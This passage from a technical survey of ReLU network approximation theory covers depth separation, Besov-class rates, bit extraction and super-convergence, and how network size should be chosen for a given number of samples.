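The lower bound is again W^(−sL), so it matches the upper bound up to at most a logarithmic factor. The bound on the maximum error depends on the dimension, but only through √d, whereas an earlier result for shallow networks and order 1/2 had a constant of 2^d.

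### Adding depth at a fixed width

One can also hold the width fixed and add layers. Song, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space*, assume only that

∫ log₂(2 + ‖ω‖₁) |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite. They call the space of such functions the log-Barron space. Since a logarithm grows more slowly than any power, it contains the spectral Barron space of every order s > 0. For these functions, a ReLU network of width d + 4 with L hidden layers attains a squared error of order 1/L.

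The logarithm reflects what a wave costs in depth. Let β be the triangle function

β(t) = σ(2t) − 2σ(2t − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. If g is a pattern on [0,1] that is symmetric about the midpoint, then g(β(t)) contains two copies of g, each squeezed to half the width. Every further application of β doubles the number of copies, so about log₂ N layers turn one wave into N. A shallow network needs a number of neurons proportional to N for the same wave.

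At d = 100, the fixed-width deep network has width 104, and each additional layer adds 10,920 parameters, compared with 102 for each additional neuron in a shallow network. Judging by these bounds, a shallow network therefore needs far fewer parameters to reach a given accuracy when C_f is moderate. Depth has the advantage when C_f is infinite or very large.

Song and colleagues also trained deep ReLU networks on synthetic targets with d from 11 to 27. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as they added layers, at a similar speed for every d. But each target was a finite sum of waves, so its C_f was finite. The experiment therefore supports the claim that d has little effect on how fast the error falls with depth, but it doesn't test functions that satisfy the log-Barron condition and have infinite C_f.

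A stronger condition, with the weight (1 + ‖ω‖₁)·log₂(2 + ‖ω‖₁), gives the same rate when the error also includes the gradient. This matters for networks that solve differential equations.

### Functions that shallow networks cannot reach

Some functions are easy for deep networks to compute but require a very wide shallow network. Matus Telgarsky's 2016 example is a sawtooth on [0,1] formed by L successive applications of the triangle function β above. It has 2^L straight pieces, and a network with L hidden layers of two neurons each computes it exactly.

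A shallow ReLU network of width W has at most W + 1 straight pieces on the line. Each piece crosses the height 1/2 at most once, while the sawtooth crosses it 2^L times. A shallow network with at most 2^(L−3) pieces is therefore on the wrong side of 1/2 for at least a quarter of the teeth, counting both those that point up and those that point down. Summing the squared gaps on those teeth gives a mean squared error of at least 1/48, whatever the weights. For L = 20, the deep network has 40 neurons, while a shallow network needs more than 130,000 to get below that error.

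Networks of intermediate depth fall in between. A network with K hidden layers of W neurons has at most (2W)^K pieces on the line, because each neuron can at most double the pieces of its input and each sum can combine the pieces of W neurons. For every whole number k, Telgarsky's general theorem gives a function that a fixed-width network with about k³ layers can compute, but that a network with about k layers cannot approximate closely without on the order of 2^k neurons.

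The sawtooth doesn't contradict the sampling theorem. Its slope is 2^L, so its Barron norm is at least 2^L, and the theorem's sufficient width is correspondingly large. Its log-Barron integral, however, grows only in proportion to L. The difficulty comes from fast oscillation rather than dimension, since the function has one input.

In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found an example in which the difficulty does come from the dimension. For each sufficiently large d, they constructed a radial function on R^d and a distribution of the inputs. A network with two hidden layers and width polynomial in d approximates the function well, but a network with one hidden layer has a squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d, however large its weights are.

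Two hidden layers are enough because the first can add up approximations of x₁², …, x_d² to get ‖x‖², and the second can apply any function to it. The lower bound uses the fact that a neuron varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a line through the origin. Weighting by the distribution of the inputs thickens this line into a thin tube. The radial function's high frequencies are spread evenly over all directions, and in high dimension it takes exponentially many tubes to cover a fixed share of them. Radial symmetry alone isn't enough for this lower bound, as the Gaussian shows. Eldan and Shamir's function also oscillates with the radius, and they choose the distribution of the inputs to suit the argument.

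In both examples a wide enough shallow network would eventually succeed. The 2026 result of Rezaei and Wojtowytsch concerns minimization problems in which no width is enough. One of their examples has a single variable. For functions u on (0,1), let

J(u) = ∫₀¹ u(x)²/x³ dx + the largest value of | |u′(x)| − 1 |.

Among Lipschitz functions, J can be arbitrarily close to 0. A zigzag with slopes +1 and −1 whose teeth shrink towards x = 0 makes the second term 0, and smaller teeth make the integral as small as needed. Among Barron functions, the minimum of J is 1, attained by u = 0. In one dimension a Barron function's slope has bounded variation, so it tends to a limit c as x approaches 0. If c is not zero, the integrand behaves like c²/x near 0 and the integral is infinite. If c is zero, |u′| is close to 0 near x = 0 and the second term is at least 1.

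Depth does not help with this problem. Any finite ReLU network with one input, however many layers it has, is a straight line close to x = 0, so the same argument gives J ≥ 1. The gap separates functions with finitely many teeth from functions with infinitely many. A second hidden layer does help with Rezaei and Wojtowytsch's thin elastic sheet, because it allows a fold along a circle.

### Residual networks

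Many deep networks in practice are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. E and colleagues constructed function spaces for them that play the part the Barron space plays for shallow networks. Their network keeps a list z of D numbers, which begins with the input x padded with zeros. Layer l updates it by

z_(l+1) = z_l + (1/L)·U_l σ(V_l z_l),

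where U_l and V_l are weight matrices and each layer has W neurons. The output is a weighted sum of the final list, with weights α.

If each layer draws its matrices at random from a distribution ρ, then for large L the list follows a differential equation in which t runs from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = average of U σ(V z) over ρ.

This is a law of large numbers for composition, in which random corrections average out along the depth of the network as random neurons do along the width of a shallow one. The distribution may also change with t. The functions that arise in this way make up the flow-induced spaces. The norm is defined using a vector of D ones that grows according to the average of |U||V|, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. It is the sum of the final vector's entries weighted by |α|, taking the smallest value over all representations of f, as with the Barron norm.

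If D ≥ d + 2, every Barron function belongs to such a space, with norm at most 2‖f‖_B + 1, and one neuron per layer is enough. If D ≥ d + 3, the space also contains compositions h(g(x)) of two Barron functions, where g takes values in [0,1], with norm at most

(‖h‖_B + 1)(‖g‖_B + 1).

This covers the spherical kink, with a rescaled copy of ‖x‖ as g and a one-dimensional kink as h.

The approximation theorem is less useful than these inclusions. It uses a stricter norm, which also limits how fast ρ changes with t. For any δ between 0 and 1, it gives a squared error of at most ‖f‖²/L^(1−δ) at a fixed width, but only if L is at least a constant times

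(W⁴ D⁶ ‖f‖⁵ (‖f‖ + D)²)^(3/δ).

With d = 100, D = 102, one neuron per layer and a norm of 1, the quantity in brackets is about 10^16, so the theorem applies only at depths beyond 10^48 times the unspecified constant, for every choice of δ. It shows that depth can replace width in the sampling argument, but only at depths too large to build.

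## Width and depth needed under the Besov condition

Shallow networks suit Barron functions because both are averages of neurons. A Besov function f is a sum of small bumps at ever finer scales, and a deep network can copy that sum bump by bump. Suzuki showed how to do this with ReLUs by choosing the N bumps that matter most for f, building each one from neurons, and adding them up. The network then has width of order N, depth of order log N and error of order N^(−s/d). Later constructions get a smaller error from the same number of parameters by storing many coefficients in each weight. However, they need great depth and extremely precise weights, and their error bounds contain unspecified constants that may be enormous in high dimension.

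### Keeping the N most useful bumps

Suppose f has Besov norm 1 and we measure the error in L^r, where r = ∞ gives the largest error at any point. As before, f is a sum of terms α_{k,j}·M(2^k x − j), with about 2^(kd) B-splines at level k. Its L^r norm is finite if s > d(1/p − 1/r).

When p ≥ r, the approximation can simply keep every bump up to level K, where 2^(Kd) is about N. Level k has an L^p norm of order at most 2^(−sk), and its L^r norm is no larger, so the omitted levels add an error of order at most 2^(−sK), which is about N^(−s/d).

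When p < r, this plan loses accuracy. A single tall, narrow bump just beyond level K can carry the whole Besov norm, and leaving it out costs an error of order N^(−(s−δ)/d), where δ = d(1/p − 1/r). Suzuki therefore uses a scheme by Dinh Dũng that also keeps the largest few coefficients at finer levels:

1. Sort the coefficients at level k by size. The i-th largest is at most i^(−1/p)·2^(−k(s − d/p)), up to a constant, because otherwise the first i coefficients alone would break the bound on the norm.
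2. Keep the n_k largest. The L^r norm of what remains at that level is of order 2^(−k(s−δ))·n_k^(−(1/p − 1/r)).
3. Set n_k = N·2^(−ν(k−K)) with ν = (s−δ)/(2δ). The numbers n_k shrink geometrically, so their total is still of order N. The error at level k comes to N^(−s/d) times a factor that also shrinks geometrically with k − K, so the total error is of order N^(−s/d).
4. Stop about log₂(N)/ν levels beyond K, where even a single tall bump is too small to matter.

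Take d = 1, s = 1, p = 1 and r = 2, a case that includes functions with jumps. Then ν = 1/2, and N = 1,024 gives K = 10:

| Level | Bumps available | Bumps kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | all |
| 12 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 32 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 |

There are about 4,500 bumps in total, and the narrowest is about 2^(−30) wide. If the same number of bumps were spread evenly over the interval, each would be about 2^(−12) wide.

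### Why the choice must depend on f

A fixed set of functions has to be ready for a spike anywhere in the domain. Suzuki collects known lower bounds on what this costs. For 1 < p < r ≤ 2, whichever N functions one fixes in advance, some f in the class has an L^r error of at least order

N^(−s/d + (1/p − 1/r)),

even with the best possible coefficients. Adaptation therefore improves the exponent by 1/p − 1/r. For p ≥ 2 the corresponding lower bound is only N^(−s/d), which leaves no gap between fixed and adapted bumps.

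The gap between adapted and fixed bumps is widest near the embedding threshold. With d = 100, p = 4/3 and r = 2, the embedding requires s > 25. At s = 30, the error falls like N^(−0.30) with adapted bumps and no faster than N^(−0.05) with fixed ones. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 2,200 times as many adapted bumps, or at least 10^20 times as many fixed ones.

### Building a bump from ReLUs

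A B-spline is piecewise polynomial, but a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it has to approximate multiplication. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that a small network can do this, starting from an approximation of the square of a single number.

Draw the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It lies above the parabola x², and the gap is largest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Lowering the line by a triangle of height 1/4 gives two chords that touch the parabola at 0, 1/2 and 1. Each chord is now too high by 1/16 at its midpoint. The two gaps are equal because the parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so a single sawtooth with two teeth corrects both. The sawtooth is the triangle function β applied to itself, which costs one more layer. After m corrections,

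x² ≈ x − β(x)/4 − β(β(x))/16 − … − β^(m)(x)/4^m,

where β^(m) is β applied m times. The error is at most 4^(−(m+1)). At x = 0.3 the successive approximations are 0.3, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.09375, and the true value is 0.09.

According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a network of width 5 with 10 hidden layers squares numbers in [0,1] to within one part in a million. A shallow network needs more than 350 neurons for the same accuracy, because its output has at most one more straight piece than it has neurons.

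Products follow from squares through the identity

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²].

Siegel (2022) shows in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that, for x and y between −1 and 1, a network of width 13 with 6k + 3 hidden layers approximates xy with an error of at most 6·4^(−k). With k = 10, the network has 63 hidden layers and an error of at most about 6·10^(−6).

A one-dimensional B-spline of degree m is a weighted sum of m + 2 powers σ(x − j)^m, and the network computes each power by repeated multiplication. The d-dimensional bump is a product of d one-dimensional splines. The network multiplies these in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on for about log₂ d rounds.

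Yarotsky's multiplication returns exactly zero whenever one of the factors is zero, so Suzuki's bumps are exactly zero outside their boxes. The error at any input x therefore comes only from the bumps whose boxes contain x, however many others there are.

Suzuki places the N bumps side by side. Each bump takes 6dm(m+2) + 2d neurons per layer, where the degree m must be large enough for the smoothness s. The depth is of order log N because each bump must be accurate to within a power of 1/N. The number P of nonzero weights is of order N log N, so the L^r error is P^(−s/d) up to logarithms. Yarotsky had already obtained this rate for functions with bounded derivatives, and Suzuki extends it to small p, including p < 1.

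The network is large but very sparse. With d = 10 and cubic splines (m = 3), each bump uses 920 neurons per layer, so a network with 1,000 bumps has a width of 920,000. A full weight matrix of that width has about 8.5·10^11 entries, of which at most one in a thousand is nonzero in this construction.

### Packing many coefficients into one weight

Each coefficient in Suzuki's network has a weight of its own. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed that a deep network can get by with far fewer weights than coefficients. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, found the best rate in both W and L for Hölder functions of smoothness up to 1. Siegel then treated Besov classes with the width fixed and the depth growing. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of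 Sobolev and Besov functions*, let both vary. For p, q, r ≥ 1 and s > d(1/p − 1/r), a fully connected network of sufficiently large width W and depth L has an L^r error of at most

C·‖f‖·(WL)^(−2s/d),

where ‖f‖ is the Besov norm and C depends on d and the smoothness indices.

With L fixed, the error is of order P^(−s/d), which matches Suzuki's rate without requiring most weights to be zero. With W fixed, P grows only in proportion to L, and the error is of order P^(−2s/d). Approximation theorists call this doubled exponent super-convergence.

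Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, explain how it works for Hölder functions:

1. Cut the cube into fine cells and approximate f in each cell by a Taylor polynomial. An error of ε takes about ε^(−d/s) cells.
2. Go through the cells along a path from neighbour to neighbour. The polynomial changes little at each step, so a few bits per cell are enough to record the change.
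3. Group the cells into larger patches, and write all the changes within a patch as the digits of a single weight.
4. Given an input x, find its patch and pick out the weight for that patch. Then read the digits one after another, updating the polynomial at each step, until the path reaches the cell that contains x.

Suppose there are a million cells, which gives an error of about 0.001 when s/d = 1/2. A network can store 1,000 cells in each weight, so it needs about 1,000 weights for storage and about 1,000 layers for reading, up to constants, instead of a million weights. Storing more cells in each weight would take fewer weights but more layers, and each layer adds parameters. The two balance when the number of cells per weight is about the square root of the total number of cells, which is where the factor 2 in the exponent comes from.

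**Bit extraction** reads the digits one at a time by repeated doubling. For example, doubling the binary number 0.1011, which is 0.6875, gives 1.375. The whole part, 1, is the first digit, and the remainder is 0.375. Doubling the remainder gives 0.75, so the second digit is 0. The next two doublings give 1.5 and 1, so the last two digits are both 1. Siegel's network does this with width 9 and four layers per digit.

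As a number increases from 0 to 1, its tenth binary digit switches between 0 and 1 about a thousand times, and its twentieth about a million times. A deep network can produce these switches, like the teeth of the sawtooth, with far fewer parameters than a shallow one.

Counting digits is a quick way to remember the general formula. A network of width W and depth L has about W²L weights, and its layers can extract about L digits from each. The resulting W²L² digits can encode about W²L² coefficients, which give an error of about (W²L²)^(−s/d).

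When p < r, the network must also store which bumps it keeps. Siegel's main new tool is a code for lists that are mostly zeros. For each nonzero entry, the code records the distance from the previous nonzero entry and then the sign. The decoding network reads the distance and sign in turn. The number of layers is again on the order of the square root of the number of bits.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump between the polynomials of neighboring cells, and its output is inaccurate in thin strips along the cell boundaries. Siegel therefore builds at least 2d + 2 networks on grids based on different prime numbers and outputs their median. The strips are thin enough that any point x lies in the strips of at most d grids. More than half of the networks are then accurate at x, so the median is too.

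### Why no ReLU network does better

Siegel also proved a lower bound for every p, q and r. For some f with Besov norm at most 1, every network of width W and depth L has an L^r error of at least a constant times

(W²L² log(WL))^(−s/d).

This matches Yang's upper bound up to the logarithm. At fixed width, a second capacity bound removes the logarithm too.

The proof uses the VC dimension V, which is the pseudo-dimension with every threshold set to zero. Suppose V = 1,000 for these networks.

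1. Cut the cube into 10V = 10,000 cells and put a smooth bump in each, pointing up or down. The bumps may have a height of order (10V)^(−s/d) without breaking the bound on the norm. There are 2^10,000 such functions.
2. Pick one point in each cell, in the same position every time. By a classical counting lemma of Sauer and Shelah, networks with V = 1,000 can produce at most about 2^4,690 patterns of signs at these 10,000 points.
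3. For any one pattern, at most about 2^4,690 others differ from it in 1,000 places or fewer. So at most 2^9,380 patterns come that close to something a network can produce. That is fewer than 2^10,000, so some arrangement of bumps disagrees in sign with every network in more than 1,000 cells.
4. Where the signs disagree, the network's error is at least the size of the bump at that point. Shifting a network gives another network of the same size, so the same arrangement defeats the networks at every position within the cells. Averaging over positions gives an L^r error of at least a constant times (10V)^(−s/d).

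The lower bound follows because the VC dimension V is at most of order W²L² log(WL), as Bartlett and colleagues proved. DeVore and colleagues use bit extraction to show that V reaches order L² at fixed width. Shen and colleagues caution that a large VC dimension is necessary for a good approximation rate but doesn't guarantee one.

### A million parameters, three ways

Let s/d = 1/2, so that the error is 1/(WL) up to constants. All the networks below have about a million parameters. A network that stores one coefficient per weight would have an error of about 10^(−3).

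| Width W | Depth L | Error | Bits needed per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11 | 3·10^(−4) | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 1·10^(−4) | 100 |
| 30 | 1,111 | 3·10^(−5) | 1,100 |

Since P is about W²L, holding P fixed makes WL about P/W. Making the network ten times narrower therefore divides the error by ten but requires about a hundred times as many layers.

The table illustrates the rate but is not a guarantee, because the theorems apply only to larger networks. Siegel's result uses a width of 25d + 31, which is at least 56. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk use a width of only 2d + 10 for Hölder classes, with an extra logarithmic factor in the error, and this covers W = 30 for d up to 10. The width must exceed d, because networks of width d or less cannot approximate some continuous functions.

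Less is known about the smallest depth. Yang notes that L must be at least s/d when r ≥ 2. Jianfeng Lu and colleagues proved in 2021 that 108s² + 2d layers are enough to reach the rate in W, up to logarithms, when f has s continuous derivatives. For s = 1 and d = 2, that is 112 layers, ten times the depth in the first row.

### The precision of the weights

The last column of the table comes from a counting argument that applies to any method run on a computer. A list of 2^B functions can approximate the whole Besov class with an error of order B^(−s/d) at best. Siegel traces this classical result to Birman and Solomyak. A network with P weights of b bits each can represent at most 2^(Pb) functions, so its worst-case error is at least of order (Pb)^(−s/d). An error of (WL)^(−2s/d) therefore requires W²L² bits in total, or about L bits for each of the network's roughly W²L weights.

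Standard 32-bit weights would be more than precise enough for the network with 11 layers, but not for the one with 1,111 layers. A million of them hold 3.2·10^7 bits, so at s/d = 1/2 the error can't fall below about 1.8·10^(−4). By this estimate, adding depth at a fixed number of parameters stops helping at around 32 layers, though constants could move that figure substantially in either direction.

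Extracting the digits also requires large weights. To separate two numbers that differ only in their n-th binary digit, Siegel's construction uses a ramp steeper than 2^n. For 1,000 digits the slope exceeds 10^301, close to the largest value a 64-bit floating-point number can hold.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk give an extreme example of how little a parameter count means without the precision of the weights. If neurons can use a periodic function such as the sine as well as ReLU, the error with P parameters falls like exp(−c√P) for some constant c. Only one weight depends on f, and its digits encode all the information about f.

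### Weights that jump

Storing coefficients as digits also means that an arbitrarily small change in f can make a weight jump by a fixed amount. This happens when a coefficient of f is just below the value at which its first digit switches from 0 to 1, because the change can flip that digit.

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that if the P parameters of a method depend continuously on f, the worst-case error is at least of order P^(−s/d), so any method with a faster rate must choose its parameters discontinuously. The proof uses all combinations of P + 1 non-overlapping bumps in which the tallest bump has height h, pointing up or down. These combinations form a closed surface of dimension P around the origin, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem any continuous map from such a surface to P numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same value. So some f and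 −f get the same parameters, and the resulting network must be wrong by at least h on one of them. The smoothness condition allows h to be of order P^(−s/d).

Any rate faster than P^(−s/d), where P is the number of parameters, needs weights that depend discontinuously on f, as Yarotsky pointed out in 2018. To reach an error of P^(−γ), with γ between s/d and 2s/d, the number of layers must also grow at least like P^(γd/s − 1), up to a logarithmic factor. With s/d = 1/2 and a million parameters, γ = 0.75 takes on the order of 1,000 layers.

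By contrast, networks with depth of order log P can achieve the rate P^(−s/d) with weights that vary continuously with f. For Lipschitz functions, the weights can be values of f at grid points. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk suspect that networks whose weights vary discontinuously with f are hard to train by gradient methods, because these methods move the weights in small steps.

### The constants

Most of these theorems don't give explicit constants. Yang doesn't compute how his constant C depends on d, nor do Yang and Fan for the constant in their 2026 extension. Working through the constructions shows how large such constants can be.

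In Suzuki's network, even the coarsest level of the expansion has (m+1)^d splines that overlap the cube. For cubic splines and d = 10, that is 4^10, or about a million. His selection scheme therefore needs N to exceed a million. Each spline takes 920 neurons, so the width must be at least about a billion. At d = 100, the coarsest level has about 10^60 splines. The error also shrinks slowly as N grows, at the rate N^(−s/d).

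Siegel's code for sparse lists is explicit enough to test in one dimension. For a list of a million integers in which 1,000 entries are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero, his bounds give a network of width 17 with about 2,300 layers, or some 700,000 parameters. A shallow network can reproduce the same list with 3,000 neurons and about 9,000 parameters by making one narrow spike per nonzero entry. Siegel's count grows only like the square root of the number of nonzero entries, so with the same share of zeros, his bounds give a network with fewer parameters than the shallow one from about six million nonzero entries.

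Siegel did not try to make these constants small, and a careful design could lower them. Still, the doubled exponent describes very large networks, so it is a poor basis for choosing between W = 300 and W = 30.

### Size and the cost of computing f

All these results concern the hardest function in a class. Kratsios and colleagues proposed in 2026 to size the network by how much computation f takes. They write a procedure for computing f as a circuit of elementary operations, such as additions, products and maxima, and replace each operation with a small subnetwork. If the circuit computes f to within ε, the network computes it to within 2ε. Bounds on the network's width, depth and number of nonzero weights follow from those of the circuit.

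For a Besov class, this argument gives the familiar rate. The sum of the best N splines is a circuit with about ε^(−d/s) operations, so a network of about that size is enough. The argument works for any feedforward architecture, including transformers, with at least one nonlinearity that isn't affine (a linear function plus a constant). Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power doesn't distinguish architectures, which should instead be compared on properties such as stability, symmetry and how well they train.

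For individual functions the count can be much smaller, but their comparison with classical theory sometimes understates what classical methods can do. For √x on [0,1], they quote a classical prediction of ε^(−2) neurons, which uses only the function's Hölder smoothness of 1/2, while their own method gives ε^(−1). Adaptive approximation needs fewer neurons than either. If a piecewise linear function interpolates √x at the points (i/N)^4 for i = 0, …, N, which cluster near zero, its largest error is below 1/(2N²), so ε^(−1/2) neurons are enough, up to a constant. For ε = 10^(−4), that is a shallow network with 71 neurons, against 10,000 by their count and 100 million by the Hölder one.

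## Matching the network's size to the number of samples

The best network size for n samples balances approximation error against estimation error. One calculation gives that size for both Barron and Besov functions.

### The cost of searching a larger class

Suppose first that least squares chooses among only K functions, that f₀ is one of them, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Let f be another candidate, and let Δ be the average of (f − f₀)² over the sample points. The sum of squared residuals of f exceeds that of f₀ by

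nΔ − 2 Σᵢ εᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ)),

where εᵢ is the noise in Yᵢ. The random part has mean zero and variance 4σ²nΔ, so f fits the data better than f₀ with probability at most exp(−nΔ/(8σ²)). Adding up these probabilities over K candidates, the chance that any candidate with Δ > 16σ² ln K / n beats f₀ is at most 1/K. Least squares therefore pays a squared error of order σ² ln K / n for the search.

There are infinitely many networks with continuous weights, but many of them give nearly the same outputs on the data. Barron therefore rounds the weights to a grid fine enough that the rounding adds little error. A shallow network with d inputs and width W has W(d+2)+1 parameters, and the number of grid values for each grows only polynomially in the sample size n. If K is the number of rounded networks, ln K is then of order Wd·log n. For deep networks, the pseudo-dimension replaces the parameter count.

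If f₀ is not among the candidates, its squared distance to the closest one is a further cost. Kohler and Langer's version of the bound, which most later proofs use, is

average squared error ≤ 2·(squared approximation error) + c·(log n)²·(ln K)/n,

where K is the number of groups left after merging networks that almost agree on the samples, and c does not depend on n or on the network.

Now let m be the capacity without its logarithms, and let the squared approximation error be A·m^(−r). The sum to minimize is A·m^(−r) + m/n. The two terms are equal at

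m = (An)^(1/(r+1)),

where each is A^(1/(r+1))·n^(−r/(r+1)). At any other m, one of the two terms is larger than this, so no choice of m can more than halve the sum. The exponent r determines the rate:

| Network | Functions | Capacity m | r | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shallow, sigmoid | finite C_f | W | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| shallow, ReLU | variation space | W | (d+3)/d | n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) |
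| deep, sparse, N splines | Besov | N | 2s/d | n^(−2s/(2s+d)) |
| deep, fully connected | Besov | (WL)² | 2s/d | n^(−2s/(2s+d)) |

When r is small, it is safer to choose a network that is too small than one that is too large. With s = 2 and d = 100, r is 0.04. At n = 10^6 and A = 1, the two terms are equal at a capacity of about 588,000, where their sum is 1.18. The sum is 0.70 at a tenth of that capacity and 6.4 at ten times that capacity.

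### Shallow networks for Barron functions

Barron proved the first result of this kind in 1994, for sigmoid networks. The inputs may have any distribution on [−1,1]^d, and the Fourier moment C_f measures frequencies by ‖ω‖₁. The outputs Y must lie in a known interval, and he clips the estimate to that interval, which can only bring it closer to f₀. This covers exact observations of a bounded function, and also labels 0 and 1, in which case f₀(x) is the probability of label 1. His bound on the squared error is a constant times

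C_f²/W + (Wd/n)·log n.

The two terms are equal at

W = C_f·(n/(d log n))^(1/2),

and the squared error is then of order C_f·((d log n)/n)^(1/2). The dimension appears in the constant but not in the exponent. With a million samples, d = 100 and C_f = 1, the rule gives a width of 27, or about 2,750 parameters, which is one for every 360 samples.

For the Gaussian exp(−‖x‖²/2) with d = 100, C_f is about 80 when frequencies are measured by ‖ω‖₁. The rule gives a width of about 2,150 and an error bound of about 3, far above the error from predicting a constant. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 1.6·10^11 samples.

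For ReLU networks one can use the sharper approximation rate for the variation space. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, balance it against the capacity. For f₀ with variation norm at most 1 on the unit ball, they choose

W of order n^(d/(2d+3))

and get a squared error of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3))·(log n)^4. They assume Gaussian noise with a fixed variance and allow any distribution of the inputs. The weights need a limit of at least 1 on their path norm, but the limit can be as loose as one likes, because the pseudo-dimension doesn't depend on the size of the weights. With a fixed limit, the rule becomes a minimum width, and wider networks attain the same rate, as Yang and Zhou (2023) proved in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*.

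If the norm of f₀ is V instead of 1, the squared approximation error grows by a factor of V², and the best width grows by a factor of V^(2d/(2d+3)). In high dimension the best width is nearly proportional to V, so a tenfold error in guessing the norm leads to almost a tenfold error in the width.

### Deep networks for Besov functions

Suzuki fits his sparse spline network by least squares, with limits on the number and size of the nonzero weights. The rule is

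N of order n^(d/(2s+d)) splines, with depth of order log n,

and the squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d))·(log n)². He assumes Gaussian noise, a Besov norm of at most 1, and a known bound F on |f₀|, at which he clips the estimate. The bound is needed to carry a small error on the samples over to new inputs.

The inputs must also have a bounded density. When p is small, the network may be inaccurate on small regions around spikes of f₀, and the average error would be large if the inputs were concentrated there.

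With cubic splines and d = 10, the construction needs more than a million splines. For s = 2, the rule gives N ≈ 19,300 with a million samples and doesn't reach the required number until n ≈ 2.7·10^8.

Fully connected networks attain the same rate without a search for the nonzero weights. Yang proved this for Besov classes in 2024, and Yang and Fan extended it to smoothness that differs by direction. When all directions are alike, their rule is

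WL of order n^(1/(4s/d+2))·(log n)^(−2/(2s/d+1)).

The rule fixes only the product WL, so many shapes qualify. With d = 10, s = 2 and a million samples, the product is about 139 without the logarithm. These networks all have WL = 140:

| Width W | Depth L | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 5,811 |
| 28 | 5 | 3,585 |
| 14 | 10 | 2,059 |

All three have the same capacity up to constants and logarithms, since the pseudo-dimension grows like W²L². For the same reason, the doubled exponent of very deep networks does not reduce the number of samples needed. At fixed width, the squared error falls like P^(−4s/d) instead of P^(−2s/d), but the capacity grows like P² instead of P, so the two approximation rates are the same in terms of capacity.

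These shapes carry no guarantee, since the width in Siegel's construction is already 281 at d = 10, more than the whole product.

The logarithms also matter at realistic sample sizes. In Yang and Fan's theorem, n always appears divided by (log n)^4. For a million samples, (log n)^4 is about 36,000, so the effective sample size is about 27. At d = 10 and s = 2, keeping the logarithms lowers WL from 139 to about 3 and raises the error bound from 0.019 to 0.39. Some of this loss comes from the method of proof. Two of the four powers arise because the theorem allows unbounded outputs, so the proof must truncate the estimate at a level that grows like log n. Yang and Zhou's theorem for wide shallow networks assumes bounded outputs and has a single factor of log n, and Nagler's for Hölder functions has none.

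More depth adds capacity whether or not it improves the approximation. Yang and Zhou also study deep convolutional networks with filters of fixed length. At depth L, the number of parameters in these networks grows like L and the capacity like L². Their squared approximation error on the variation space falls like L^(−(d+3)/d). In terms of capacity, r is then (d+3)/(2d), half the value for shallow networks, and the guaranteed squared error is n^(−(d+3)/(3d+3)). At d = 100 that is n^(−0.34), compared with n^(−0.51) for one hidden layer. The slower rate is an upper bound, so a better analysis might improve it.

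Yang and Zhou proved that shallow ReLU networks attain the optimal rate for Hölder functions, n^(−2s/(2s+d)) up to logarithms, for every s below (d+3)/2. The width is of order n^(d/(2s+d)), and the limit on the path norm must grow with n. With d = 10, s = 2 and a million samples, this gives about 19,300 neurons, 232,000 parameters and a path norm limit of about 85. The deep networks in the table attain the same rate with far fewer parameters.

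The theorems differ in their conditions:

| Result | Outputs | Inputs | Logarithmic factor in the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron, sigmoid | in a known interval | any distribution on [−1,1]^d | (log n)^(1/2) |
| Yang and Zhou, shallow ReLU | Gaussian noise | any distribution on the unit ball | (log n)^4 |
| Suzuki, sparse | Gaussian noise, known bound on \|f₀\| | bounded density on the cube | (log n)² |
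| Yang and Fan, fully connected | exp(cY²) has a finite average for some c > 0, \|f₀\| is bounded | any distribution on the cube if s > d/p; bounded density if only s > d(1/p − 1/2) | (log n)^(8s/(2s+d)) |

### Why no method has a faster rate

The minimax rates for both families follow from H(ε), the logarithm of the number of functions needed to come within ε of every member of the class in L². Siegel and Xu found that H(ε) is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)) for the unit ball of the variation space. For a Besov class, it is of order ε^(−d/s).

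Consider two functions whose L² distance is ε. With Gaussian noise, n samples provide about nε²/(2σ²) units of information for telling them apart. Singling out one of e^(H(ε)) functions takes about H(ε) units. A method can therefore reach a distance of ε only when nε² is at least of order H(ε). Solving nε² = H(ε) gives

- ε² = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) for the variation space,
- ε² = n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for the Besov class.

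Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron turned this heuristic into a theorem, which Yang and Zhou apply to the variation space. Parhi and Nowak (2021) had already proved a matching lower bound for the closely related space BV² in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. Their upper bound is for a shallow network trained with weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights.

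The networks in the rules above attain these rates up to logarithmic factors, except that Barron's rate of n^(−1/2) is slower than the minimax rate. For functions with a finite C_f, Ma and Yang's minimax rate becomes n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), which is noticeably faster than Barron's when d is small.

### A million samples

The next table applies the rules at n = 10^6 to functions whose norm, or C_f, is 1. It omits constants everywhere and logarithms in all rows but the first. Each cell gives the network size, then the squared error.

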